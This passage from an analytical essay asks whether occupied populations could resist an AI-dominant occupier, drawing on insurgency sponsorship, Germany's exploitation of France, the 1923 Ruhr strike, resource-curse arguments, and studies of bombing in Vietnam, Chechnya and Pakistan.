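A resistance can get round such bans if a neighbouring country will shelter it and sell or give it what it needs. In RAND's study, insurgents with a state sponsor did much better than those whose sponsor had withdrawn. This may be partly because governments back rebels who look likely to win and abandon those who look beaten.

Individual wars also suggest that insurgents depend on outside support. Hammes describes Pakistan's tolerance of the Taliban as a problem Washington never solved, because Pakistan wanted a hedge against India and the Afghan government could not accept Pakistan's support for the Taliban. Greece's communist rebels collapsed in 1949 within months of Yugoslavia closing its border to them, although the Greek army had also received large amounts of American aid. Lithuanian partisans fought Soviet rule from 1944 to 1953 with wide local support but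 almost no outside supplies, and about 20,000 died. The Soviet authorities also deported more than 100,000 Lithuanians, which may have done as much to end the war as the partisans' isolation.

Eritrea is evidence against the view that a resistance needs a sponsor. Its rebels won their war against Ethiopia in 1991 with little help from any great power, largely using weapons captured from Ethiopia's Soviet-supplied army. They did, however, have access to Sudan, where they could move supplies and shelter refugees.

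Sponsors can also supply things a resistance could never make. Defense One recalls how Soviet helicopter pilots in Afghanistan were shocked when their opponents received American Stinger missiles, and warns that a rival such as China could one day equip guerrillas better than the soldiers they were fighting. The AI equivalent might be access to a current model running safely in a data centre abroad. The resistance's AI could then be no further behind the occupier's than the sponsor's own.

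If the occupier had a decisive strategic advantage, it might deter every government from supplying the resistance. Myanmar shows how much one supplier can matter. Most of the resistance's drones there came from China, and a decision by the Chinese government helped double their price, even though China had no AI lead over everyone else and smuggling continued.

Some suppliers would remain. Small states might help in secret, and criminals will sell to anyone who pays. Emigrants can send money, as those from Myanmar have done to pay for drones. The occupier's own citizens might also help. In the 1970s the Provisional IRA got many of its rifles from sympathisers in the United States, Britain's closest ally. A power willing to watch its own population as closely as the one it occupied could block much of this.

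Resistance movements have often made up for shortages with captured equipment, and an occupier that relied on machines would leave more of it to capture. But unlike rifles, networked machines may still be under their former owner's control. CNN reported that after Russian troops took nearly $5 million worth of farm machinery from a dealer in occupied Melitopol in 2022, the dealer locked it remotely, so the people who had it couldn't use it. A captured robot might still be worth taking apart, even if it were locked.

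### Sabotage of an automated occupier

Automation gives a resistance new things to damage. An occupation run by machines depends on software, communications, charging points and repair yards, and a failure in any of them could stop many machines at once. An army of conscripts has no such common point of failure. For this reason, Vaniver thought saboteurs might keep some power even when crowds had lost theirs.

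Open models make part of this work cheaper. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that an open model could write working attacks on a web browser, for about $1,000 each, before users received a security update. But the same skill helps defenders, and the side with the better model can search its own systems first. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as a period in which defenders can prepare. That period is now a few months, but an AI-dominant occupier might have years, which it could use to find most of the flaws that a weaker model could find.

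The occupier would have less control over people with physical access to its systems. Unless machines also did the work, people would have to clean depots and deliver spare parts, and they could deliberately do those jobs badly without any AI. The occupier's safest course would be to employ no local people near important systems, which would cost more.

Defense One also expects drones and malware to let insurgents strike an occupier's distant homeland. Mack began from the fact that insurgents could not do this. Such attacks would cause losses at home however many robots the occupier used in the occupied country. They might also convince the occupier's public that its own survival was at stake, and by Mack's reasoning the public would then accept a longer and harsher war.

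### Evidence that would favour the weak

The Sahel's insurgents face little opposition in the air, so more of their successes would add little to the argument that diffusion favours weak groups. The convincing case would be a group that, without a state sponsor or a foreign refuge, kept inflicting serious losses for several years on an army with good counter-drone defences. The evidence would be stronger still if the group used parts made locally or bought for ordinary civilian use, because an occupier cannot easily ban everyday goods such as washing machines and bicycles.

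Myanmar may provide a partial test. Researchers could count the resistance drones that get through each month in districts near the Chinese border and in districts supplied by other routes. If the number recovered everywhere while jamming and border controls stayed in place, the resistance would have adapted faster than a state with two powerful backers. If it recovered only where smuggling resumed, supply would be the better explanation.

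An article in Georgetown Security Studies Review suggests counting how often past military technologies favoured one side. Earlier research by the same author indicated that machine guns probably helped insurgents more than the governments fighting them, and rifles and roadside bombs seem to have done the same. Unlike these weapons, however, an AI model needs regular updates to compete with the occupier's.

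## Whether a dominant power would need the population or the territory

Strikes, sabotage and ambushes give a population leverage only if they keep the occupier from getting something it wants. A dominant power that wanted a country's taxes would need millions of people there to keep working. If it only wanted to destroy a rival's shipyards, it might never have to deal with anyone who lived nearby.

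### What a hegemon might want

| Aim | Control over people that it requires | What the population could withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Labour and taxes | Daily obedience from most adults, for years | Work, skill and money |
| Raw materials | Control of the sites, the routes to them and the people living along those routes | Safe passage and some labour |
| A friendly government | Influence over the leaders and officers who control everyone else | Obedience to those leaders |
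| Disarmament | Almost none to destroy visible weapons, but access to stores and workshops to check that nothing is left | Information and access |
| A halt to rival AI projects | Little while such projects need huge data centres, more if they shrink | Information and access |

An occupier's aims can also grow. The United States went into Afghanistan in 2001 to destroy al-Qaeda and was soon paying for ministries, schools and an army.

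### What Germany took from occupied France

The political scientist Peter Liberman concluded in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) that a ruthless conqueror can exploit an industrial society at a profit. Many scholars had thought that nationalism made modern countries unprofitable to conquer. Liberman examined five cases, including the German occupation of Western Europe from 1940 to 1944 and Soviet rule over Eastern Europe. He estimated that a resentful conquered country was worth about half as much economically as a committed ally.

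France was Germany's most valuable conquest. *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2006) explains how money moved from France to Germany.

1. Germany charged France 20 million Reichsmarks a day for the cost of the occupation, far more than the occupation cost. It also fixed the exchange rate at 20 francs to the mark, which overvalued the mark by at least half and made French goods cheap for German buyers.
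2. The French central bank created the francs, 400 million a day, and credited them to a German account.
3. German agencies spent them on French goods.
4. The collaborating French government at Vichy tried to hold down inflation with taxes, bonds, rationing and price controls.

France paid Germany about 37% of its GDP in both 1941 and 1942, and 55.5% in 1943. Occhino and colleagues cite the historian Alan Milward's estimate that the occupied countries together gave Germany revenue equal to 40% of what it raised from its own taxpayers. France supplied 42% of that revenue.

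Frenchmen did most of the collecting of what Germany took from France. Vichy's officials reasoned that Germany would otherwise take the goods by force, and their cooperation kept Germany's costs low. Liberman thinks economic development makes a people easier to exploit, because the occupier has more ways to put pressure on them and they have more reason to collaborate. A factory worker in Lille needed wages and a ration card every week, whereas a peasant with a hidden store of grain could hold out longer.

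Germany seems to have lost little production to resistance. Liberman attributes the decline of the occupied economies to a shortage of raw materials. But when Germany began to draft French workers for its own factories on a large scale in 1943, tens of thousands of young men went into hiding and some joined armed groups. Germany had much less trouble taxing people through their own government than moving them to its factories.

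In Eastern Europe and the Balkans, Germany mostly plundered. The Wilson Center's *Occupied Economies*, a summary of a book by Hein Klemann and Sergei Kudryashov, links the plunder to partisan warfare and the collapse of normal society there. Plunder was only one cause of the partisan warfare, since Germany also killed far more civilians in the east than in the west, and many partisans had Soviet support and forests to hide in.

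Alex Danchev, a professor of international relations, raised the main objection to Liberman in Times Higher Education's *Vassals can be good for you* (1996). An occupation may be profitable while the conquest as a whole is ruinous, because it brings other powers into the war. Coalitions of this kind defeated both Germany and Japan. Liberman had already made the same point. But an AI-dominant hegemon would by definition have no rivals able to form such a coalition, so the best reason for thinking conquest unprofitable would mostly disappear.

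Four years is also a short time. The Soviet Union took machinery and reparations from Eastern Europe in the 1940s, but by the 1970s it was selling its allies oil below world prices, partly to avoid unrest like the Polish strikes of 1970. The strikers had no hope of defeating the Soviet army, but they made the empire more expensive to maintain.

### The Ruhr in 1923

French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main coal and steel district, in January 1923 after Germany defaulted on its reparations. Workers refused to cooperate, and officials and employers joined them. *Ruhr Occupation* (2016), the historian Conan Fischer's entry in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, describes the resistance as overwhelmingly non-violent.

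The occupiers expelled German officials and their families, took over taxing the mines and sealed off the district from the rest of Germany. Food ran short, and families sent 300,000 starving children to farms elsewhere. The German government paid to support the idle mines and factories, which destroyed its finances and currency. On 26 September a new chancellor, Gustav Stresemann, called off the resistance.

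In May 1923 the French premier, Raymond Poincaré, presented a balance sheet to show that the Ruhr occupation was paying for itself. Wanganui Chronicle's *Ruhr Occupation* (1923) gives the figures up to 1 May. The occupation had cost 63.65 million francs. Customs, licences, forests and fines had brought in 36 million, and the troops had seized coal and coke worth 36.68 million, which left a surplus of about 9 million. But most of the coal that Germany had been delivering as reparations stopped coming after the troops arrived, and the balance sheet leaves out that loss.

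France beat the strike that autumn, when mine owners agreed to resume deliveries, but it gained little. Its finances were getting worse, and it had to ask Britain and the United States for help. Both opposed French domination of Europe, and the settlement that followed required France to leave.

Liberman's conclusion applies only to conquerors who are free to be ruthless, and he found that popular opposition could foil those who were not. France in 1923 was fairly harsh but depended on its allies' money. The strikers depended on a government outside the occupied zone that could print money to pay them. People living under an AI-dominant occupier would probably have no outside government to pay them, and the occupier would have no creditors to restrain it.

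### How far rulers depend on obedience

The American political scientist Gene Sharp developed the best-known theory of non-cooperation in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973). He argued that rulers get all their power from other people, who accept their authority, staff their offices, supply skills and materials, and punish those who disobey. Habit, fear and belief keep people obeying, but if enough people stop, the ruler has nobody to collect taxes or arrest those who refuse to pay.

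A foreign occupier brings many of these things from home, so the people it rules can withhold only what they supply themselves. That share was large in France but has shrunk in the West Bank. Well over 100,000 West Bank Palestinians worked in Israel before October 2023. After the Hamas attack, Israel suspended most of their permits, citing security, and recruited workers from India and other countries. Israeli building work slowed badly for a time, but Palestinians now have much less labour to withhold from Israel. Robots could replace the labour of other occupied peoples in the same way.

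The peace researcher Johan Galtung saw this difficulty in Sharp's theory decades ago. He argued that when the oppressor does not depend on the oppressed, non-cooperation has to work through intermediaries whom the oppressor does depend on or at least listens to, such as its own citizens.

Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan provided the main statistical evidence in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011). They compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that 53% of the nonviolent ones succeeded, against 26% of the violent ones. They argue that this is because nonviolent campaigns attract more people, and more kinds of people. Some participants have relatives in the police or the army, and those relatives may refuse to shoot.

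Nonviolent campaigns had a large advantage over violent ones against a country's own regime, but only a slight one when the aim was territorial, such as ending an occupation. Foreign soldiers lack the family ties to protesters that can make a regime's own soldiers reluctant to use force, and robots would have no such ties.

Nonviolent revolutions have also become less likely to succeed. In a 2020 article, *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, Chenoweth puts their success rate at about 65% in the 1990s, nearly twice the rate since 2010. Average participation at a campaign's peak fell from 2.7% of the population to 1.3%. Chenoweth blames this fall, a preference for street demonstrations over strikes, and governments that have learned how to respond. If recent movements have neglected strikes, an occupied people who used them might do better than these figures suggest, provided that the occupier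 still wanted their work.

### If machines did the work

Economists use the term "resource curse" for the tendency of some oil-rich governments to neglect their people, whose taxes they do not need. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) extends the idea to AI. Its introduction says that automating all work would remove the economy's need for regular people, and that powerful actors would then lose their incentive to invest in them. In an earlier essay with the same title, Drago had written that artificial general intelligence would resemble coal or oil more than the plough or the steam engine, because a few rich actors would control it.

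Drago and Laine write about people's place in their own economies, but their argument applies even more strongly to an occupation. Citizens whose work had lost its value might still have votes, courts and the sympathy of the people in charge, while a conquered population usually has none of these.

Not all oil states behave as the theory predicts. In the early 1970s Oman's new sultan, Qaboos, faced a rebellion in the province of Dhofar. He spent oil money on wells, clinics and amnesties there, while British and Iranian troops helped him defeat the rebels by 1976. He wanted peace in Dhofar even though he did not need its taxes. An armed threat can therefore lead a ruler to provide services to people whose labour he does not need, but only if the rebels can still do damage.

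Until automation is complete, it might make conquest more attractive without making the population unnecessary. The occupier's yearly gain is roughly

gain = share of output taken × output − cost of control

Suppose an occupier takes 37% of the output of a country of 40 million people, the share Germany took from France in 1941. Controlling the country with soldiers alone would cost $1.04 trillion a year, at 20 soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants and the American cost per soldier. A force of 80,000 personnel and 2.4 million machines might cost $224 billion.

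| | Output | Gain with soldiers | Gain with mostly machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor country ($7,000 per person) | $280 billion | −$936 billion | −$120 billion |
| Rich country ($45,000 per person) | $1.8 trillion | −$374 billion | +$442 billion |

With machines, occupying the rich country yields a large profit instead of a loss, but the poor country is still not worth taxing. These figures are for an occupier that has to police everyone itself. Germany profited from occupying France without robots because French police did much of the policing.

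But strikes would still reduce the occupier's gain, which would fall from $442 billion to $109 billion if non-cooperation halved the rich country's output. A population that the occupier wanted to tax would therefore keep a good deal of leverage even if it could not hide any fighters.

Partial automation gives each remaining worker more of that leverage but makes the workforce easier to replace or coerce. A port that once employed 1,000 people might now need only 100. If their tasks are essential, those 100 can stop all traffic by walking out, so each has ten times as much power as before. But the rest of the city no longer has any influence over whether the ships move, and the occupier has to replace, bribe or frighten only 100 people. It could probably fly in substitutes within days.

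*Breaking the Intelligence Curse*, the Future of Life Institute's notes to an interview with Drago, names tacit knowledge as a barrier to automation. This is what people know from practice and have never written down, such as how an old refinery behaves in hot weather. The barrier would be higher for an occupier that had just taken over somebody else's power stations and water mains, built to different standards and perhaps damaged in the war. It might need the local engineers for years. If it recorded them at work and trained its machines on the recordings, it would need them less over time, so they would have more to gain from striking early in the occupation than later.

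A dominant power with fully automated industry might care little about tax revenue. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, lists as one open question whether computing capability will become a decisive resource for national power. If it does, cheap electricity and minerals could be worth more to a conqueror than millions of taxpayers.

### Mines, wells and ports

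Guarding a mine takes far fewer machines than governing a country. At about $12,500 a tonne, a mine that produced 500,000 tonnes of copper a year would have an annual output worth $6.25 billion. If the copper went to port on a 1,000-kilometre railway, guarding the track with three machines per kilometre, at $50,000 a year each, would cost $150 million a year, or 2.4% of the copper's value.

The mine's losses depend on how many attacks get past the guards and how long each one closes the line. If one attack a week succeeds and closes the line for three days, the mine loses 43% of its sales, or about $2.7 billion, which is 18 times the cost of the guards. If the occupier repaired the track within six hours, the loss would be under 4%. Fast repairs, perhaps by robots, might therefore be worth more to the occupier than better guards.

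A small group closed one of the world's largest copper mines. In 1988 landowners on the island of Bougainville, angry about pollution and their share of the profits, began attacking the Panguna mine's installations, including its power lines. The company shut the mine in May 1989, and it has never reopened. Papua New Guinea, which governed the island, had a small and poorly equipped army, so Panguna is better evidence of how exposed a mine can be than of how well a rich power could protect one.

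Saboteurs in Iraq had far less money than the United States, but they kept the northern export pipeline to Turkey shut for much of the time between 2003 and 2007. In the Niger Delta, militants had cut Nigeria's oil production by roughly a quarter or more before the government offered them an amnesty and monthly payments in 2009. Production then recovered. The militants won money because paying them cost less than fighting them. That is about the most that many occupied peoples could hope for from this kind of leverage.

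Offshore resources give local people much less leverage. Angola's oil output grew through most of its civil war, from 1975 to 2002, because the main fields were under the sea and tankers carried the crude away. A dominant power that could choose where to get its minerals might prefer offshore deposits or mines near the coast.

The occupier could also do without most local workers. The mining company Rio Tinto runs driverless ore trains across north-western Australia, supervised from Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away. Thousands of people still fly in to maintain the mines and equipment, but an occupier could also fly in its own maintenance workers.

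### Rule through a client in Venezuela

American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, in what the US government described as a law-enforcement operation. They did not stay to occupy the country. The vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became interim president, and most of Maduro's officials kept their jobs.

The United States has since gained a great deal of control in Venezuela. Washington controls the country's oil revenues, and Rodríguez needs a State Department official's permission to spend them, according to the Financial Times, quoted in Goddard's *Delcy Rodríguez Cashes In On Bargain With Trump* (2026). The newspaper also reports that she has set aside 20% of the country's reserves for a firm in which the Pentagon holds a stake. The first cargo under the agreement reached Texas on 27 October, according to RTVE's *EE.UU. recibe el primer cargamento de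 petróleo venezolano* (2026). American companies signed further oil and power deals in Caracas in early December, according to Mendoza's *US Energy Official Visits Venezuela Again* (2026).

President Trump called the oil a gift from Venezuela to the American people. Rodríguez's government had defended the agreement by saying that Venezuela keeps ownership of its oil and sovereignty over it (both statements reported in Perfil's *Trump complica gratis a Delcy Rodríguez*, 2026).

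This is good evidence that a strong power can get raw materials and a compliant government without governing the population itself. The Venezuelan army and police still deal with the population, so Venezuelans who took up arms would be fighting other Venezuelans. AI may have had little to do with this outcome, since the United States had overwhelming military superiority and Rodríguez had seen what happened to Maduro.

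But the arrangement depends on her government surviving and on the next one keeping its promises. In early December, White House officials warned the opposition leader María Corina Machado not to disturb the oil deals, including the largest, in which a Pentagon office holds 35%, according to The Rio Times' *US Warns Venezuela Opposition on Oil Deals* (2026). The warning suggests that Venezuelan politics could affect the contracts. A free election might change the terms more than an insurgency could.

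Oil workers might also have leverage. In December 2002 a strike at the state oil company cut Venezuela's production to a small fraction of normal within weeks. President Hugo Chávez outlasted the strikers and dismissed about 18,000 of them. The strike cost the country billions of dollars, and production never fully returned to its earlier level. A client in Rodríguez's position would have to explain such losses to Washington.

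Client rulers in Saigon and Kabul fell once American forces had left. A hegemon with dominant AI could give its client better surveillance and also use it to monitor the client. It could replace a disobedient ruler, but each new ruler would need officers and officials willing to serve, and they might become harder to find after several replacements.

### Disarmament from the air in Iran

The United States and Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and went to war with the country again on 28 February 2026. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Palantir's Maven system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

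One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, and Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Whatever the cause, fast targeting makes outdated records more dangerous because people have less time to notice mistakes. A list of 1,000 targets that was 99% correct would still contain ten mistakes.

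In June, Iran and the United States released the text of an agreement to end the war. Iran promised to dilute its enriched uranium and could resume selling oil. The United States promised to waive some sanctions and, after a final nuclear agreement, to help release a $300 billion reconstruction fund that countries in the region would support (Al-Monitor, *Iran to dilute its enriched uranium under accord with US*, 2026). American officials called this "a major, major win" (CNA, *Iran agrees to dilute uranium under peace deal, says US*, 2026), and Iran also declared victory (Euronews, *Iran declares victory and Israel holds its ground*, 2026). The war had by then killed thousands of people and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and many analysts expected the agreement to collapse (Hussain, *No victory, no defeat*, 2026).

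The bombing wrecked much of Iran's nuclear programme. But experts warned in August that Iran might still have enough uranium enriched to 60% for up to ten bombs after further processing, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026).

By November, Iran had kept inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) out of the bombed sites for 17 months. The United States and three European governments accused it of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). The agency was also "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared in 2025 but never let it inspect (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Iran replied that it could not discuss monitoring while under threat of attack, but reaffirmed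 that it would resume its obligations once conditions allowed (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026).

The United States and Israel could destroy buildings they could see, but to learn what remained, they needed people inside the country to give them access. Iran's government could demand concessions in return, and the terms of the June agreement suggest that it won large ones. But it had this leverage because the state survived and still had an army, and guerrillas played no part. A defeated people with no government of their own would have to rely on scientists and officials refusing to talk.

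The uranium in question weighs less than half a tonne. Better AI would help sort satellite images and intercepted calls, but it might not find material that nobody had moved or mentioned.

A hegemon that relied on distant surveillance to enforce disarmament might end up occupying a country because it could not be sure the country had disarmed, as Iraq's experience suggests. UN inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and did not return for four years. In 2003 the United States invaded to remove weapons that it said Iraq had kept. It found no stockpiles and faced an insurgency.

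### Finding rival AI projects

Large AI projects are much easier to find than half a tonne of uranium. A data centre with 100,000 advanced chips draws well over 100 megawatts, as much as a small city, and satellites can photograph the buildings, power lines and cooling equipment. Very few companies can make the chips, so a hegemon could also control the supply. It could order a government to close such a site and bomb the site if the government refused, and the people living nearby would have no say.

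The difficulty may grow with time. Suppose that a dangerous project needs 100 megawatts today and that better methods cut this to a third each year. After four years it would need about 1.2 megawatts, which an ordinary factory might use. The hegemon would then have to inspect many more buildings, and it would want engineers to report on their employers. But its own AI would also have improved by then. A project that would have threatened its lead at the start might no longer matter, unless it could help build a weapon such as an engineered virus, which would be dangerous however far ahead the hegemon was.

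Inspecting a country takes less cooperation than governing it. A country might have a few hundred sites worth checking, and its leaders could order the owners to let inspectors in. But if people saw the inspections as a national humiliation, a government that allowed them might lose the next election or face a coup.

### Where resistance would still matter

Resistance would matter most to a dominant power that wanted to tax a productive workforce, and would keep mattering until machines could run the economy without local help. It could also disrupt mines and wells that depended on long overland routes, though a rich occupier might absorb the losses or pay the saboteurs to stop. If the occupier ruled through a client government, strikes, elections and mutinies could bring that government down.

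A power that only wanted to destroy warships or shut large data centres would need almost nothing that the population could withhold. It would therefore have good reason to limit itself to such aims for as long as it could. People might keep their own government, language and laws under such a power, since it would gain little by interfering with them, but they would have no defence if it later decided it wanted their land.

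## How much violence an occupier would be willing to use

Guerrillas have usually fought armies that could have killed far more people than they did. The United States never used nuclear weapons in Vietnam, where using them could have brought the Soviet Union or China into the war. Resistance has often worked because the occupier would not use unlimited force, or could not keep using it for long.

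Earlier occupiers faced limits on their use of violence from voters at home, troops who might refuse orders, the law, other countries and deaths among their own soldiers. AI could loosen some of these limits. Even then, an occupier would have to decide whether more violence would help it, and researchers disagree about whether it would.

### Bombing in South Vietnam

*Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War* (Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas, 2011) covers more than 10,000 hamlets in the second half of 1969. American officers rated each hamlet on a five-point scale, from full government control to full Viet Cong control. The researchers recorded each hamlet's rating in July, whether there was an air strike within two kilometres of it in September, and its rating in December.

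Bombing was associated with gains for the Viet Cong. Of the hamlets they fully controlled in July, 74% of those that were bombed were still under their full control in December, compared with 51% of those that were not. American aircraft mostly bombed places where the Viet Cong were already strong, which could produce this pattern even if the bombs had no effect. But the result held when Kocher and colleagues accounted for each side's strength in the surrounding district, and when they compared bombed hamlets with similar ones that were not bombed.

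Their explanation is that bombing is indiscriminate. People can avoid selective violence by staying out of the insurgency, but villagers could not avoid bombs that way. If the insurgents were better at surviving the raids than other villagers, joining them could look safer than staying out.

Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, compared hamlets that differed in little except how much bombing they received. The comparison relied on how an American military computer rounded numbers.

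1. American advisers answered 169 questions about each hamlet's security, politics and economy.
2. The computer turned most of the answers into 19 partial scores, each between 1 (very insecure) and 5 (very secure), with several decimal places.
3. It rounded each partial score to the nearest whole number and combined the results into one rating.
4. Officers who planned air strikes saw only the final rating. It was one of several things they considered, and they were more likely to send aircraft where it was low.

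Suppose that a rating averages two rounded scores and then rounds down. A hamlet with scores of 4.7 and 4.5 gets a 5 and a 5, so its rating is 5. A hamlet with 4.7 and 4.49 gets a 5 and a 4, so its rating is 4. The hamlets are equally safe for any practical purpose, but planners were more likely to bomb the one rated 4. In its simplest form, the estimate is

effect of bombing = (difference in outcome across the threshold) ÷ (difference in bombing across the threshold)

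For example, if guerrilla squads were 3 percentage points more common just below a threshold than just above it, and air strikes were 10 points more common, the estimated effect of a strike would be 30 points. During a trial in 1969, the computer calculated ratings but planners did not receive them, and hamlets on either side of the thresholds then had similar outcomes. This supports the view that bombing caused the later differences.

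| Outcome in a hamlet | Effect of average bombing, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Viet Cong guerrilla squad present | 27 points more likely (average 38%) |
| Viet Cong political organisation active | 25 points more likely |
| Viet Cong attack on local forces, officials or civilians | 9 points more likely |
| Local government collects taxes | 25 points less likely |
| Access to primary school | 16 points lower |
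| Participation in non-communist organisations | 13 points lower |

Bombing made the Viet Cong more active, which lowered a hamlet's next rating and made further bombing more likely. An AI system that chose targets from recent reports of unrest could repeat this cycle much faster, unless somebody checked whether its strikes were causing the unrest.

The estimates apply to hamlets where a rounding difference in the rating could decide whether to bomb. The planners knew little about most of these hamlets, and they would have bombed a known headquarters whatever its rating. The results are therefore strong evidence against bombing with poor intelligence, but they do not cover an occupier that knew who lived in each house and could strike one without hitting the next.

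Dell and Querubin also compared hamlets on either side of a boundary between two military regions. The US Army relied on firepower in its region, while the Marines put small units in villages and did more to provide services in theirs. Hamlets on the Marines' side had fewer Viet Cong attacks, and people there thought better of the United States. The Army and Marines may have differed in other ways too, but their areas had been similar before they arrived.

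### Shelling in Chechnya

In Chechnya, a region of southern Russia, indiscriminate fire seemed to have the opposite effect. *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (Lyall 2009) examined 159 Russian artillery strikes on populated places between 2000 and 2005. Much of the shelling followed a doctrine of firing at random intervals to make insurgents afraid to move, and some of it came from drunken soldiers. The army was therefore less likely to have picked places where it expected trouble.

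Lyall paired each shelled village with a similar one that had not been shelled, and counted insurgent attacks in the 90 days before and after the shelling. The average number of attacks fell from 2.11 to 1.50 in the shelled villages and from 2.15 to 2.05 in the others.

effect = (1.50 − 2.11) − (2.05 − 2.15) = −0.51

That is 24% fewer attacks than the shelled villages had before. Across all the strikes, it comes to about 81 fewer attacks. Lyall estimates that this saved the lives of about 71 Russian soldiers and allied Chechen militiamen, though the true number could be anywhere from 25 to 120. The shelling killed at least 265 people, nearly four for each life it saved on the Russian side, so only an army that valued its own men far above the villagers could call it a success.

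A blogger at Duck of Minerva, in *The Logic of Violence in Counterinsurgency* (2009), doubted that the shelling was truly random. If gunners tended to avoid places where attacks were about to increase, the estimate would make shelling look more effective at reducing attacks than it was. Ninety days is also a short time in a war that lasted years.

### Why the findings differ

Part of the disagreement may come from what the studies measured. Insurgents who fully control a village have little need to attack anyone there, so a fall in attacks can mean either that they are losing or that they have won. Kocher and colleagues therefore think control is the better measure. They also suggest that Chechen groups, which organised village by village, were more exposed to pressure from frightened neighbours. The Viet Cong had a national hierarchy and help from North Vietnam, so villagers had much less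 chance of persuading them to leave.

The amount of violence may also matter. Zhukov (2022), in *Repression Works (just not in moderation)*, counted government operations, which ranged from arrests to shelling, and rebel attacks in Chechnya's 14 districts each month from 2000 to 2012. In one estimate, the expected number of rebel attacks in a district the following month was less than one after no government operations, 18 after 100 operations, and less than one again after 250. Data on 71 countries showed a similar curve in most of them, between 60% and 96% depending on the source and method.

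Zhukov's explanation is that civilians support whichever side is less dangerous to support. Moderate repression angers people without making it riskier to support the rebels than the government. When repression passes some threshold, the rebels lose supporters faster than they can replace them, even if the government is killing more innocent people than the rebels are.

The falling part of the curve is based on fairly few cases, since the average Chechen district had only 17 government operations a month. Moscow also gave much of the policing to the Kadyrov family and its militia, which took in many former rebels, and this may have reduced attacks in the same years. Earlier brutality did not end Chechen resistance permanently, since Stalin deported almost the entire Chechen population in 1944 and Chechens were fighting Russia again fifty years later.

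On this theory, AI could give an occupier two ways to pass the threshold of violence needed to suppress resistance. Better information should lower the threshold, because a government that knows who its opponents are can punish them without punishing everyone else. In Zhukov's data, the threshold was about 5.7 standard deviations above the usual monthly level of repression for governments with many secret police agencies, and 11.5 for those with fewer. Machines would also let an occupier sustain more violence, which would be a much bloodier way to pass the threshold.

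### Governments that won by coercion

Jacqueline Hazelton, a political scientist, argues in *Bullets Not Ballots* (2021) that governments have usually beaten insurgents through force and deals with elites, and rarely by winning popular support through reform. The elites, such as warlords, defectors and rival politicians, brought fighters and information. Governments used force against both the insurgents and the civilians who supplied them. In Malaya, often cited as a model of winning hearts and minds, the British moved about half a million people, mostly ethnic Chinese, into guarded settlements. In Dhofar, Hazelton thinks, recruiting former rebels and the campaign to cut off the insurgents' food mattered more than the sultan's development programme.

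Hazelton mostly chose wars that others had used as evidence for reform, so they are a good test of that view. But the governments won these wars, so studying them can't tell us how often the same methods failed. South Vietnam's government also moved villagers into guarded settlements, and much of that programme had collapsed by 1964.

Deals with elites limit violence somewhat, because an occupier that needs a warlord's fighters has to be careful about killing his relatives. If machines did the fighting, the warlord would have less to offer. He might still be useful for telling the occupier what his followers would accept.

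In *'Death Solves All Problems'* (2016), Daniel Byman argues that Western writing on counterinsurgency neglects authoritarian governments, some of which have defeated insurgents through mass repression, control of movement and intelligence services that penetrate deep into society. Such governments can accept heavy losses and keep the worst news out of the press. Their successes weaken the claim that brutality is always self-defeating, though Byman recognises that it can leave behind grievances and unstable states.

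Dictatorships tend to receive poor information because officials are afraid to report failure. Machines that reported straight to the capital could ease this problem. An AI-dominant democracy could become less constrained by casualties and publicity, as Byman says dictatorships are, without formally changing its constitution.

### Drone strikes in Pakistan

The American drone campaign in Pakistan's tribal areas is the best-studied case of fairly precise killing from a distance. It began in 2004 and involved more than 400 strikes, mostly against al-Qaeda and the Pakistani and Afghan Taliban. In *The Impact of US Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan* (2016), Patrick Johnston and Anoop Sarbahi compared areas week by week from 2007 to 2011 and found that militant attacks were less frequent and less deadly where and when the drones struck.

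Asfandyar Mir and Dylan Moore later estimated the effect of the whole US drone programme, including the fear it caused between strikes. They found 9 to 13 fewer insurgent attacks a month in the affected area, which had about 21 a month the year before. In *What Explains Counterterrorism Effectiveness?* (2018), Mir credits detailed intelligence, some of it obtained with Pakistan's help, that the United States could act on quickly. Militants who thought they were under drone surveillance found it harder to meet, travel and trust each other.

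Critics of the campaign argued that each strike created new enemies. Johnston and Sarbahi could not test this, because they had no data on recruitment. Aqil Shah interviewed people from North Waziristan, where most of the strikes took place, and reported in 2018 that he found little evidence of such an effect there or in Pakistan as a whole. But Faisal Shahzad, who tried to set off a car bomb in New York's Times Square in 2010, cited drone strikes among his reasons.

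The precision of the strikes is disputed. Dell and Querubin cite data from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that put civilians at 25% of those killed in Pakistan. The US government reported in 2016 that all its strikes outside Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria had killed roughly 2,500 people from 2009 to 2015, of whom between 64 and 116, or less than 5%, were civilians.

Rules, as well as technology, seem to have affected how many civilians drone strikes killed. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted at least 89 civilians killed in 128 CIA drone strikes in Pakistan in 2010, and no more than four in 27 strikes in 2013. The drones changed much less over those years than the number of civilians killed per strike. The White House had tightened its rules for strikes, though the CIA may also have had fewer targets left in crowded places.

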